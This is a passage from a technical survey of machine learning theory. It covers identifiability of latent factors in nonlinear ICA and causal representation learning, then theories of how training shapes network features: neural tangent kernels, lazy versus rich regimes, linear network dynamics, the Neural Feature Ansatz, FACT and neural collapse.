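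Khemakhem and colleagues prove that each recovered coordinate is a function of one factor, though the factors may be recovered in a different order, if each factor has either one statistic that is not monotonic or two or more that are twice differentiable. Both cases also require mild smoothness conditions on the mixing.

The exception is Gaussian factors whose means change with u while their variances stay fixed. If z has mean μ(u) and identity covariance, then a rotated vector Rz has mean Rμ(u) and identity covariance. Its components are still independent given u, so the factors are identifiable only up to a linear map.

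### Estimating the factors

Time-contrastive learning, which Hyvärinen and Morioka introduced in 2016, estimates the log-density differences by cutting a recording into segments and training a network to predict which segment each sample came from. With segments of equal length, the optimal classifier's log-odds of segment τ against segment 0 are exactly log p(x | τ) − log p(x | 0). The network computes these log-odds as a linear function of its last hidden layer h(x), so at the optimum h(x) is a linear transformation of the statistics T(z). Linear ICA can then remove the remaining linear mixing under further conditions. Hyvärinen and colleagues require the number of segments to grow without limit and the segments' distributions to vary randomly.

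With limited data, the classifier can do well without separating the factors. Khemakhem and colleagues built a dataset in which the mean of one observed variable, x2, changed strongly between segments. The network could classify almost perfectly from x2 alone, without accurate log-densities, and it failed to recover the factors.

Generalised contrastive learning, from a 2019 paper by Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, extends the method to other auxiliary variables. The network learns to distinguish real pairs (x, u) from pairs with u shuffled. The optimal network's log-odds are log p(x | u) − log p(x). The Jacobian appears in both terms and cancels again, leaving log p(z | u) − log p(z). The auxiliary variable could be a class label, the sound that accompanies a video, or the previous observation x(t − 1). Using the previous observation gives a time-series method called permutation-contrastive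 learning. In that case the factors' distributions needn't drift, but each factor must depend on its own past. If that dependence is linear and Gaussian, the factors must have different autocorrelations, as in linear ICA.

The identifiable variational autoencoder (iVAE) of Khemakhem and colleagues fits the whole model. It replaces the usual Gaussian prior with a factorised prior p(z | u), whose parameters a network computes from u. The encoder also takes u as input, and training maximises a lower bound on log p(x | u). The simulations used five factors and 40 segments of 1,000 samples, well above the 11 segments the theorem requires for five factors with two statistics each. iVAE reached an MCC above 0.95, while a plain VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TC-VAE did not recover the factors. iVAE also recovered the factors on the dataset where time-contrastive learning had failed.

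It is less clear whether iVAE converges to the right answer with unlimited data. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that it does if the encoder's family of distributions contains the true posterior and training finds the global maximum. In a later review, Hyvärinen and colleagues (two of whom also worked on iVAE) call variational methods "unlikely to be statistically consistent" because they rely on approximations. The two statements are compatible because the proof's first condition rarely holds. The iVAE encoder used a Gaussian with independent coordinates, and a nonlinear decoder rarely produces a posterior that simple.

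### Weak variation and finite data

Identifiability theorems depend only on whether L is invertible, but with finite data it also matters how close L is to being singular. The inverse of Lᵀ multiplies any error in the estimated log-density differences. In the three-segment example, this doubles every error. Suppose instead that segment 1 has variances of 0.5 and 0.526, and segment 2 has the same variances in reverse order. L is still invertible, but errors in the direction that distinguishes z1² from z2² grow by a factor of 20, while errors in z1² + z2² hardly grow. An estimate could therefore recover the right plane but badly confuse the factors within it. The approximate definitions of identifiability by Nelson and colleagues suit this situation better than exact ones.

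A factor whose distribution never changes with u gives L a row of zeros. For example, if u is a label for an object's shape, and colour has the same distribution for every shape, then u does not help identify colour. This can be useful in time-contrastive learning, where a network with fewer hidden units than observed variables can discard stationary noise and keep the factors that vary.

Extra segments make the model partly testable. With more than dk + 1 segments, the log-density differences must still be combinations of the same dk statistics, plus constants. If they span a larger space, the model is wrong. The user can also fit the model to two separate sets of segments and compare the recovered factors, or check whether the outputs are independent within segments held out of training. A wrong model might pass all of these tests, so they can't show that the true factors were independent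 given u.

Success on real data is harder to judge because the true factors are unknown. Hyvärinen and colleagues report an application to magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields produced by brain activity. Researchers trained a nonlinear ICA method on recordings from 652 people, then used its features to classify whether 24 other people were meditating. The features worked better than linear ICA and a fully supervised classifier. This is good evidence that they were useful, but features can help a classifier even if they don't each correspond to a single source.

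### Restricting the mixing function

A researcher without an auxiliary variable can assume more about g, but it is hard to find a restriction that excludes the false solutions and still permits realistic mixing.

Requiring g to preserve distances locally rules out nonlinear mixing when there are as many observations as factors. The requirement means that the columns of g's Jacobian are orthogonal and have length 1. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* includes a proof that such a function must be a rigid map. Differentiating the orthogonality condition shows that the dot product of any second derivative of g with any column of the Jacobian equals its own negative and is therefore zero. All the second derivatives must then be zero, so the mixing is linear.

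The mixing can be curved when there are more observed variables than factors. For example, g(z1, z2) = (cos z1, sin z1, z2) rolls a flat sheet into part of a cylinder without stretching it. Flattening the surface recovers the factors up to a rigid map, and linear ICA can then recover them up to order and sign if at most one is Gaussian. The assumption that mixing doesn't stretch the sheet can be partly checked, because it rules out surfaces such as a sphere, which can't be flattened without stretching. But even if the surface can be flattened, the true factors may not measure distance along it. The generating process might have used the square of z1, say, as its factor.

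Independent mechanism analysis, which Gresele and colleagues proposed in 2021, requires the columns of the mixing function's Jacobian to be orthogonal but lets their lengths vary, so that each factor influences the observations in its own direction. This excludes the counterexample at the start of this section. Suppose the true mixing is the identity, x = z, so the columns are orthogonal everywhere. The false mixing function g′ has columns roughly 130 degrees apart at x = (0.9, 0.5), and they are orthogonal only where z1 = z2 or z1 + z2 = 1. But excluding known counterexamples does not prove that none remain. In 2022, Buchholz and colleagues proved identifiability for the narrower class of conformal maps, whose Jacobian columns are orthogonal and equal in length at each point, but gave only partial results for the wider class.

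One can test the assumption by comparing how well a model with orthogonal columns and an unrestricted model fit the data. If they fit equally well, that is only weak support, because orthogonality depends on the units of measurement. Doubling the scale of one observed variable generally makes the columns no longer orthogonal, so using the assumption requires a reason to think the chosen units are right.

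Sparsity restricts which observed variables each factor can affect. Moran and colleagues (2021) use this approach in a variational autoencoder. Suppose that, for each factor, two observed variables are invertible functions of that factor alone. Without noise, each variable in such a pair determines the other, so the pairs can be identified from the data, and either variable determines its factor up to an invertible function. The argument doesn't use independence. A blend like T would violate the assumption by making every observed variable depend on several factors. Survey data with several questions about each trait might meet this assumption. Photographs are less likely to, because a change of lighting can alter every pixel.

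### Structured priors and consistent runs

Another approach uses an unobserved auxiliary variable. For example, the factors may come from a mixture of Gaussian clusters, with no record of which cluster produced each sample. Kivva and colleagues (2022) proved identifiability for such priors when g is piecewise affine, meaning linear plus a constant on each of several regions, as in a network of rectified linear units. The values of a Gaussian mixture density on any small region determine the whole density. One affine piece therefore determines the mixture up to an affine map, and differences between the clusters' variances can remove the remaining ambiguity, much as segments do. The counterexample doesn't apply because Φ is not piecewise affine. Clusters in the data are some evidence for such a prior, but their shape in latent space can't be checked directly.

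In experiments, learned clusters have done as well as given labels by one measure. In *I Don’t Need u*, Willetts and Paige (2021) trained 480 models on three standard datasets of small images (MNIST, CIFAR10 and SVHN) to compare iVAE, which received the class labels, with a plain VAE and with VaDE, a VAE that learns a mixture of Gaussian clusters without labels. They trained ten networks per configuration from different random seeds and measured the MCC between runs. VaDE and iVAE did not differ significantly (p = 0.422). The plain VAE scored significantly lower than both, but they doubted that the gap mattered in practice.

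A high p-value doesn't show that two methods are equally good, and the scores measure only consistency between runs. The models also had 50, 90 or 200 latent variables with two statistics each, so the iVAE theorem requires at least 101 different labels, but each of these datasets has only ten. The theorem therefore gave no guarantee for the iVAEs in this comparison, and their consistency must have come from something else, as VaDE's did.

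Willetts and Paige accept the impossibility results and attribute the agreement to the biases of particular architectures and inference methods. That explanation is about training, so it belongs to feature-learning theory.

### Interventions and causal factors

Methods that use an auxiliary variable u require the factors to be independent given u, but often they aren't. For example, the position of a lamp affects the position of a shadow, and both may be factors of interest. Causal representation learning allows factors to cause one another and uses data from interventions to separate them.

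Suppose z1 causes z2, so that p(z) = p(z1)·p(z2 | z1), and an experimenter changes how one factor arises but leaves everything else the same, including the mixing function. Subtracting the old log-density of x from the new one again cancels the Jacobian, along with the term for the unchanged factor. An intervention on z1 therefore leaves log p̃(z1) − log p(z1), where p̃ is the new distribution, and this difference depends only on z1.

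An intervention on z2 changes the log density by an amount that usually depends on both z2 and its cause z1. A second intervention on z2 can remove the dependence on z1. If both interventions cut the link from z1 and draw z2 from distributions p̃ and p̂, the difference in log density between the two altered datasets is log p̃(z2) − log p̂(z2), a function of z2 alone. If this function and the corresponding one for z1 are invertible, the experimenter recovers both factors up to invertible functions, without assuming that they are independent.

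Experimenters can sometimes guarantee these conditions by design, for example by moving the lamp and leaving the camera fixed. But in data from different hospitals or years, several factors may have changed at once, along with the measuring equipment. Changes in the mixing function are especially damaging because the Jacobian no longer cancels.

Nonlinear ICA can also help find the causal direction between two observed variables. If x1 causes x2, then x1 = f1(e1) and x2 = f2(x1, e2), where e1 and e2 are independent disturbances. The disturbances act as the latent factors, and the experimental condition acts as u. After recovering the disturbances, the user tests each observed variable for independence from each disturbance. Only x1 and e2 should be independent, which identifies x1 as the cause.

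Khemakhem and colleagues tried this on functional brain scans of the hippocampus, where the results can be checked against known anatomy. The graphs from iVAE and from time-contrastive learning both contained connections that the anatomy rules out. Only the iVAE connections could be read as indirect effects through other regions.

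## How training changes a network's features

Feature-learning theory follows one network's weights from their initial values through training, whereas identifiability theory considers only the solutions. It mainly distinguishes networks by whether their hidden layers change during training.

Here, a network learns features if training changes h(x), its hidden representation of a given input x. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose the name "learning mechanics" for the field that studies such changes. They want a theory, modeled on physics, that describes how weights move under gradients and predicts measurable averages such as test error. They report that theorists still argue over a full definition of feature learning but agree that it requires at least a change in h(x). This is a weak requirement, since training that only doubled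 every value in h(x) would meet it.

### Training with a fixed kernel

Let f(x; θ) be the network's output and ∇f its gradient with respect to the weights θ. If the weights stay close to their initial values θ₀, the network is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

This function can be highly nonlinear in x, but it is linear in the weights. Training it is therefore linear regression on the entries of ∇f(x; θ₀), which don't change. The neural tangent kernel is the dot product of these gradients for two inputs:

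K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀).

It measures how much a gradient step on x′ changes the output at x. For gradient descent with very small steps on half the summed squared error,

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)·[f(xᵢ) − yᵢ].

When K is constant, this equation can be solved using the eigenvectors of the matrix of K values between all pairs of training inputs. The part of the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue κ shrinks as exp(−κt), so the network fits the directions with the largest eigenvalues first. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), by Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, introduced this kernel and proved that it stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. The trained network then makes the same predictions as kernel regression, which predicts from weighted similarities to the training inputs.

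Theorists call this lazy training. They can calculate much about it because the architecture affects the result only through K. Simon and colleagues describe accurate predictions of test error from the kernel and the structure of the input data. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model is close to this regime. However, they note that the fixed-kernel theory often overestimates how much data a real network needs, because real networks adapt their hidden features to the task. Training in which the hidden features adapt is called rich.

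### What selects the regime

Training is lazy if the network can fit the labels without moving its weights far. Multiplying the output by a constant α changes how far they have to move. In the coin example, the label was y = √2·x1, and the hidden unit that carries x1 started with a hidden weight w of 1 and an output weight a of 0. With the multiplier, training ends when αaw = √2. Since w² − a² stays at 1, the final hidden weight satisfies w² = (1 + √(1 + 8/α²))/2. The part of the kernel that acts on x1 is proportional to a² + w², which rises from 1 to √(1 + 8/α²).

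| Output multiplier α | Final hidden weight w | Growth of the kernel along x1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.83 | 28-fold |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3-fold |
| 30 | 1.001 | 0.4% |

All three networks reach zero error. If the second hidden unit started with a nonzero weight on x2, both factors remain linearly recoverable in all three networks, so the linear R² would not distinguish rich training from lazy training.

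Simon and colleagues reproduce a 2019 experiment by Chizat and colleagues that shows the same effect in a nonlinear network. A "student" network with 200 rectified linear units learned to match a "teacher" network with three units on two-dimensional inputs. With a multiplier of 0.1, the student's hidden weights grew and clustered around the teacher's directions. With a multiplier of 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

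The width of the hidden layer matters through the way the output depends on it. Take

f(x) = N^(−1/2) Σᵢ aᵢφ(wᵢ·x),

where N is the number of hidden units, φ is the activation function and the initial weights are random and of order 1. The kernel is an average over units, so it becomes deterministic as N grows. Each weight moves by only about N^(−1/2), but the N small movements add up to a sizeable change in the output. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) derive both facts, that the kernel converges at initialisation and that it then stays constant. The explicit factor N^(−1/2) is necessary. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022), a survey, compares it with the usual practice of drawing the output weights with variance 1/N instead. The untrained networks have the same distribution of outputs either way, but under the usual practice the initial kernel grows without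 limit as the layer widens.

If the factor is 1/N and the learning rate grows in proportion to N, each weight moves by an amount of order 1. The initial output then shrinks to zero as the network widens. The hidden features still change in the infinite limit, so infinite width alone does not make training lazy. The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, extends this scaling to deep networks. According to Simon and colleagues, Yang and Hu found that every scaling under which training neither explodes nor stalls leads to one of these two limits, with hidden features either frozen or changing.

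Engineers can use this theory to tune a small model and reuse its settings on a large one. In transformers trained on the text dataset WikiText-2, for example, the best learning rate fell as width increased under the standard scaling but stayed nearly constant under μP. Simon and colleagues caution that the theory describes very wide networks and doesn't fully explain why reusing settings works so well at ordinary widths.

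The size of the initial weights can also change which solution training reaches. The standard example is a diagonal linear network, in which each input coordinate has its own hidden and output weights. Suppose its coefficients β1 and β2 fit the data exactly whenever 2β1 + β2 = 2. Training from large initial weights is lazy and reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squares, (0.8, 0.4). Training from very small initial weights is rich and reaches the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, (1, 0), which ignores the second input.

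*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when such a network trains on one task and then on another. The relative size of the initial weights in the two layers doesn't affect which coefficients the network learns on the first task, but it does affect the hidden weights that produce them. Two networks can therefore compute the same function after the first task and still learn different things on the second, because their features differ. Small initial weights in the earlier layer let the network reuse its old features and refine them. In the paper's experiments, the same initialisation choices also affected generalisation in image classifiers and in transformers trained on modular arithmetic.

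### Solving the two-layer linear network

Features stay fixed in lazy training but change in rich training. To predict how they change, theorists need a model whose weights interact but whose equations they can solve. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved one such model in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (2013). It has a linear hidden layer, ŷ = W₂W₁x, and is trained by gradient descent with very small steps on squared error.

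Assume that the inputs are white. The training data then affect the weights only through the input-output correlation matrix Σ = E[yxᵀ]. Its singular value decomposition is

Σ = Σₖ sₖuₖvₖᵀ,

where each mode k links an input direction vₖ to an output direction uₖ with strength sₖ. Saxe and colleagues chose initial weights that are aligned with these modes, so that the modes don't interfere with one another. Let a be the weight from one mode's input direction into the hidden layer, and b the weight from there to its output direction. Then

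τ da/dt = b(s − ab), τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ is a time constant, the inverse of the learning rate. The product u = ab is the strength of the mode in the network, and it obeys τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). If the weights start balanced, with a = b, they stay balanced, and the equation becomes

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

The factor a² + b² is this mode's part of the tangent kernel. In lazy training it would stay constant, and u would approach s exponentially. Here it equals 2u, so a mode that starts near zero grows slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off at s. The time to get from u₀ to u is

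t = (τ/2s)·ln[u(s − u₀)/(u₀(s − u))].

Two modes with s = 3 and s = 1, both starting at 0.001, reach half strength at about 1.3τ and 3.5τ. When the stronger mode is halfway, the weaker one is at 1.4% of its final strength. Starting both at 0.000001 moves the halfway times to 2.5τ and 6.9τ, so smaller initial weights separate the stages further. A network with no hidden layer doesn't have these stages. With zero initial weights, both of its modes reach half strength at the same time, 0.69τ.

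Saxe and colleagues compared their formula with simulations on 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output properties generated from a branching tree. The formula was a reasonable approximation for linear networks with small random initial weights, even though those weights were not aligned with the modes. Networks with tanh hidden units followed similar curves, but Saxe and colleagues warn that the agreement for nonlinear networks probably depends on the problem.

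The solution also describes the hidden layer. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) show that small initial weights lead to

h(x) = R·(√u₁ v₁·x, √u₂ v₂·x, ...),

where R is an arbitrary rotation (possibly with a reflection) that reflects a symmetry of the weights. If the initial weights aren't small, R can be any invertible matrix. Starting small therefore reduces the uncertainty about the final representation from a linear map to a rigid one, which the loss alone would not do. Individual hidden units can still blend several modes.

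### Modes are not latent factors

Saxe and colleagues used this solution to explain why children tend to learn broad categories before narrow ones. In a small dataset about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, the mode that separates animals from plants is stronger than the modes that separate bird from fish or tree from flower, so the network learns the broad distinction first. An earlier simulation of a nonlinear network had produced the same order.

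It is tempting to conclude that the network has discovered how the world is organised. But the modes come from Σ, which depends on the labels as well as the inputs. In the coin example, x1 and x2 are white mixtures of the true factors z1 and z2. Consider two tasks on these same inputs:

- If the labels are (3z1, z2), the modes are z1 with strength 3 and z2 with strength 1.
- If the labels are (3x1, x2), the strengths are again 3 and 1, but the modes are x1 and x2, which are proportional to the sum and difference of the factors.

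The two networks have identical learning curves, with one mode reaching half strength at 1.3τ and the other at 3.5τ. Only the first network's modes are latent factors, so learning in clear stages is no evidence that a network has found the true factors. If the labels are (z1, z2), both strengths are 1 and the modes aren't unique, because any rotated pair of directions is also a valid decomposition.

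The linear network uses correlations with the labels to determine the rotation that whitening leaves open, whereas linear ICA doesn't use these correlations. ICA fails on Gaussian inputs, but making the inputs Gaussian would not change the network's training if Σ stayed the same.

Real inputs usually have unequal variances, which also affect the hidden features. In natural data, the k-th largest variance often falls roughly as a power law, k^(−α). Nakamuta and Teramae (2026), in *Learning Reshapes Power-Law Anisotropy in Internal Representations*, solved a wide two-layer linear network with such inputs and a target whose squared strength along the k-th input direction falls as k^(−β). The hidden layer's variances start with the same exponent as the inputs, α. Early in rich training, each hidden weight grows in proportion to the input variance times the target's strength. The learned part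 of the hidden variance is the input variance times the square of that weight, so its exponent is 3α + β. Later the exponent falls to α + β if most of the learning happens in the first layer, or to α + β/2 if both layers share it.

With α = β = 1, the exponent therefore goes from 1 to 4 and then to 2 or 1.5. Only the strongest directions change, and in lazy training the exponent stays at α. In a nonlinear network, Nakamuta and Teramae found that the exponent went from α to α + β over a limited range of directions in the rich regime and stayed at α in the lazy regime. The exact result requires the inputs and the target to have the same principal directions, which real data may not have. But it shows that a power law in a trained layer need not come from the inputs alone.

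### Directions learned in stages

A linear network can only choose among linear functions of x. To study nonlinear features, theorists often use multi-index targets, in which the label depends on a high-dimensional input through only a few directions:

y = g(w₁·x, ..., wᵣ·x).

The inputs are usually independent standard Gaussians. A network learns features here if its first-layer weights concentrate on the few relevant directions. Simon and colleagues cite proofs that such networks need fewer samples than kernel methods.

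Why are the directions learned in stages? Consider a hidden unit with small initial weights w and a smooth activation function. Expanding its gradient in powers of w gives an initial movement of

c₀·E[yx] + c₁·Mw, where M = E[y·xxᵀ]

and c₀ and c₁ are constants. Let the target be y = x1 + x1x2. The first term, E[yx], points along x1, so w first grows in that direction. In M, the only nonzero entries are those that link x1 with x2, and both are 1. Once w has a component along x1, Mw therefore points along x2. Learning the first direction makes the second one visible, and theorists call targets of this kind staircases.

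For y = x1 + x2x3, learning x1 doesn't help the network learn x2 or x3. The weights along x2 and x3 must grow from their small random initial values, which takes longer. Learning a direction takes even longer if the label has no first- or second-order correlation with it. The information exponent measures this difficulty for targets with one relevant direction.

A network can learn directions that are relevant to the target but differ from the variables in its formula. For y = x1x2, the first term is zero and the eigenvectors of M with nonzero eigenvalues are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Early training therefore amplifies the sum and the difference of x1 and x2. The target can be computed from these just as well, because x1x2 = [(x1 + x2)² − (x1 − x2)²]/4.

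### A theory of hierarchical features

Deep networks learn new features from features they have already learned. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, propose a theory of this process, Neural LoFi, in which each layer goes through the calculation just described. They assume that the initial weights are very small, with each layer's much smaller than those of the layer before, and that the layers train one after another. A unit's early movement then again depends on the average of y·h(x) and on M, with the current representation h(x) in place of x. Repeated steps amplify the eigenvectors of M with the largest absolute eigenvalues, which suggests a simplified procedure:

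1. Compute M = E[y·h(x)h(x)ᵀ] from the training data, starting with h(x) = x.
2. Project h(x) onto its strongest eigenvectors, along with the direction most correlated with the label.
3. Pass these projections through random nonlinear units to get the next layer's h(x), and repeat.

A linear readout of the last layer makes the predictions. The procedure does not use backpropagation, the usual method of sending errors back through all the layers.

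The theory predicts how much data each feature requires. A candidate feature φ(x) has a signal of |E[y·φ(x)²]|, and the network can learn the feature once this signal exceeds the random variation in its sample average. With n samples, this variation is roughly proportional to √(D/n), where D is an effective count of the directions not yet learned. Depth helps if each layer makes the next useful feature detectable. A target that is a complicated function of x can then be a simple function of an intermediate layer.

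Dandi and colleagues tested this on a model in which they chose the intermediate variables. The inputs are d independent Gaussians. The first hidden variables, about √d of them, are quadratic functions of the inputs. The label depends only on one further variable, which is a quadratic function of these hidden variables. A method with a fixed kernel needs on the order of d⁴ samples to beat guessing, while Neural LoFi needs on the order of d^2.5. For d = 100, ignoring constants, that is 100 million samples versus 100,000. In simulations with d between 80 and 140, the error fell and the overlap with the chosen variables rose near the predicted sample size.

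Dandi and colleagues also applied the procedure to CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, with the task of distinguishing animals from vehicles. It matched or beat networks trained by gradient descent when there was little data or early in training, but those networks did better with more data and training. Its first convolutional filters responded to colour, contrast and edges, much like those of ordinary trained networks. They also compared the procedure's eigenvectors with reference eigenvectors computed from 60,000 images, and found that the eigenvectors stabilised at around the predicted sample sizes. This supports the formula for when a direction emerges from noise, but it doesn't test whether gradient descent learns the same directions, because both sets of eigenvectors come from the simplified procedure.

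Another experiment measured how far the eight main directions in each layer of a four-layer network lay within the directions selected by Neural LoFi. The overlap grew in steps, one layer after another, when gradient descent trained one layer at a time, but these clean steps disappeared when it trained all layers together, as is usual in practice. These results therefore support the theory better as an account of early, layer-by-layer learning than of ordinary training to convergence. The theory also leaves out attention, the mechanism at the core of transformers, and features that correlate with the label only at third order or above.

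### From solvable models to real networks

These theories predict broad quantities, including test error, the order and timing of learning, the spectrum of a hidden layer and the number of samples needed to learn a feature. Apart from the planted models, they rarely predict what a particular hidden unit will represent. Simon and colleagues accept this and argue that a useful theory should describe averages and omit much of the detail.

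They also acknowledge a gap between the models and real networks. Fixed-kernel theory allows nonlinear functions of the data but not interacting weights, while deep linear networks have interacting weights but compute only linear functions of the data. Solvable models with both features exist only for special cases such as Gaussian inputs. Many theorists expect real networks to behave like noisy, finite versions of infinite ones. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis, but nobody has yet stated it precisely or proved it. The success of μP is some evidence for it, but no theory can reliably predict from the data and architecture how quickly a large model's loss will fall as the model grows.

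### Features and the world

The theorems about fixed kernels and linear networks contain no variables for the process that generated the inputs, and they apply even if the labels are random. Random labels on a finite training set still have singular modes, and a linear network with small initial weights would learn the strongest modes first, just as it does when it learns about animals and plants. Such a theorem can correctly predict a network's features even when those features correspond to nothing outside the training set.

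Models with planted directions are the exception. The researcher chooses the teacher's weights or the intermediate variables, and so can compare the learned features with the true ones in a theorem or a simulation. In the experiment with three teacher units, the student's weights clustered around the true directions only in the rich regime. Dandi and colleagues also planted their hierarchy, so they could measure recovery of the hidden variables as well as prediction error.

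The meaning of recovery still depends on identifiability. If y = g(Wx), where the rows of W are the planted directions, then for any invertible matrix T the label is also a function of TWx. Without a restriction on g, even unlimited data can determine only the subspace that the directions span, so a theorem about recovering individual directions needs a further assumption. In the teacher experiment, that assumption is the restriction to three rectified linear units, because three such units generally could not produce the same function from mixtures of the original directions.

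The planted variables also differ from the latent factors of the earlier sections in that they determine the label but do not generate the inputs. A network that finds them has therefore recovered the labelling rule, but it has not inverted a mixing function. Linear ICA could not find them from the inputs alone, because the inputs are Gaussian.

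## What structure trained features take

The solvable models in the previous section mostly predict quantities such as test error or the time needed to learn a direction. Four other results describe the trained features themselves: which input directions a layer amplifies, how examples are arranged in a classifier's last layer, which functions a network computes when it learns modular addition, and how a narrow layer stores many variables at once.

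### The Neural Feature Ansatz

A weight matrix W stretches some input directions more than others. The matrix WᵀW records by how much, because ‖Wv‖² = vᵀWᵀWv for every direction v. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that training makes WᵀW match a second matrix, which depends only on the function f that the network computes. This is the average gradient outer product,

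AGOP = E[∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ],

where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the input and the average runs over the training data. Its leading eigenvector is the direction in which a small change to the input changes the output most, on average.

The Neural Feature Ansatz is an educated guess that WᵀW is proportional to AGOP^α for some power α > 0. It also applies to a deeper layer if ∇f is the gradient with respect to that layer's input. The 2022 version had α = 1, and the same group later used α = 1/2.

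In the sum-label example, the trained network computes √2·x1, so its AGOP is the rank-one matrix diag(2, 0). The AGOP's one direction combines both latent factors. The first layer has WᵀW = diag(2, c²), so the ansatz holds exactly only if c = 0.

The first evidence came from Radhakrishnan and colleagues, who trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks and found a median correlation above 0.85 between the entries of the two matrices. They subtracted the initial weights before computing WᵀW, so the correlation reflects what training added.

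For linear networks the ansatz is a theorem. Let f(x) = W₂W₁x. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ constant. If that difference starts at zero, then at any later time

AGOP = W₁ᵀ(W₂ᵀW₂)W₁ = W₁ᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ)W₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)²,

which is the ansatz with α = 1/2. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the proof to L layers and found that α must be 1/L, so no single exponent suits every depth. They also covered initial weights for which the difference isn't zero. Weight decay, a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² on the weights, then shrinks the difference in proportion to exp(−2λt), and the ansatz holds in the long run.

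They also showed that the ansatz can fail for a nonlinear network that fits its data perfectly. Take the target ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2), where ReLU(t) is t if t is positive and 0 otherwise, with inputs spread evenly over the four quadrants. A network with two such hidden units and no biases can match this target only by giving each input its own unit. With equal weights, WᵀW is then the identity. The AGOP is

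¼ · [2 1; 1 2],

and no power of it is diagonal. If x1 and x2 are the latent factors, this network has separated them perfectly, while the leading direction of its AGOP is their sum.

The matrices also don't determine how the hidden units divide up the directions, because replacing W by QW, for any rotation Q, leaves WᵀW unchanged. Even where the ansatz holds exactly, it determines which subspace a layer amplifies and by how much, but not whether each unit corresponds to one factor.

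The subspace also does not have to contain the factor the researcher cares about. *Feature learning as alignment* (2024) points out that if a network has learned its target well enough for their gradient matrices to agree, the ansatz implies that the first layer encodes the structure of the task. That structure belongs to the labelling rule on the training data, including any accidental correlations. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network that detected lipstick in photographs of celebrities with 90.79% accuracy. Both WᵀW and the AGOP highlighted the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered accuracy by only 3.66%, but replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22%, to slightly above chance. The network mostly used a factor that was correlated with lipstick, presumably because people who wear lipstick often wear eye make-up as well.

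### A condition that holds at convergence

Simon and colleagues list the ansatz among deep learning's simple empirical laws, which they compare to Hooke's and Kepler's laws. In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) looked for a relation they could derive instead of guess, and found one with a three-line derivation.

Let h(xᵢ) be the input to a layer with weights W, and let ℓᵢ be the loss on example i. Training with weight decay minimises the average loss plus (λ/2)‖θ‖². Where the gradient with respect to W vanishes,

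λW + (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ h(xᵢ)ᵀ = 0,

where gᵢ is the gradient of ℓᵢ with respect to the layer's output Wh(xᵢ). Multiply on the left by Wᵀ. By the chain rule, Wᵀgᵢ is the gradient of ℓᵢ with respect to the layer's input, written ∇ₕℓᵢ. Rearranging gives

WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σᵢ (∇ₕℓᵢ) h(xᵢ)ᵀ.

The right-hand side is called FACT. A sum of loss gradients can give the weights even though those gradients are close to zero in a well-trained network, as a one-dimensional case shows. Let f(x) = a·w·x, with inputs of variance 1, labels y = 2x, half the squared error as the loss and λ = 0.1. At the optimum a = w and w² = 1.9, so weight decay leaves an error of 0.1x. The loss gradient with respect to x is −0.1x · 1.9, so FACT is 0.19/0.1 = 1.9, which equals w². The leftover errors are proportional to λ, so dividing by λ recovers the weights. The ansatz agrees in this case, since the AGOP is 1.9² and its square root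 is 1.9.

On networks trained to fit MNIST and CIFAR-10, FACT generally correlated with WᵀW more strongly at convergence than the AGOP did. FACT also needs no exponent. In deep linear networks, its cosine similarity with WᵀW was at least 0.999 at every depth, whereas the AGOP had to be raised to the power 1/L.

FACT and the AGOP work about equally well for learning features. The Recursive Feature Machine of Radhakrishnan and colleagues alternates between fitting a kernel method and reweighting the input directions by the AGOP of the fitted function. When Boix-Adsera and colleagues replaced the AGOP with FACT, average accuracy over 120 tabular datasets was 85.22%, compared with 85.10% for the AGOP and 83.71% for a kernel that learns no features.

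The AGOP can also differ almost completely from WᵀW, as in an artificial dataset where the label is 0.02·x1x2 + x3x4. Nearly every data point is (1, 1, 0, 0), and one in 100,000 comes from a grid on which all four coordinates vary. At the common point, the output responds only to x1 and x2, so these dominate the AGOP. But W must also fit the rare points, and because the coefficient of x3x4 is 50 times that of x1x2, W mostly amplifies x3 and x4. After training, the cosine similarity with WᵀW was 0.994 for FACT and below 0.068 for the AGOP.

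FACT requires weight decay, and Boix-Adsera and colleagues report that its correlation with WᵀW is poor for most of training and rises sharply at the end. It also holds wherever the gradient vanishes, whether or not the solution is good. A close match therefore confirms that training has converged, but the equation alone can't predict which of several possible sets of features a run will reach. The ansatz is less reliable at the end of training but is a bolder claim, because it links the weights to the learned function without using the loss.

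### Neural collapse

Classifiers trained for long enough often develop a very regular last layer, just before the final readout. Papyan and colleagues described the pattern in 2020 and called it neural collapse. It has three parts:

- The representations of all training examples in a class converge to their class mean.
- The class means, measured from their overall centre, have equal lengths and the largest possible equal angles between them. With K classes, the cosine between any two is −1/(K − 1).
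- The readout weights for each class point along that class's mean.

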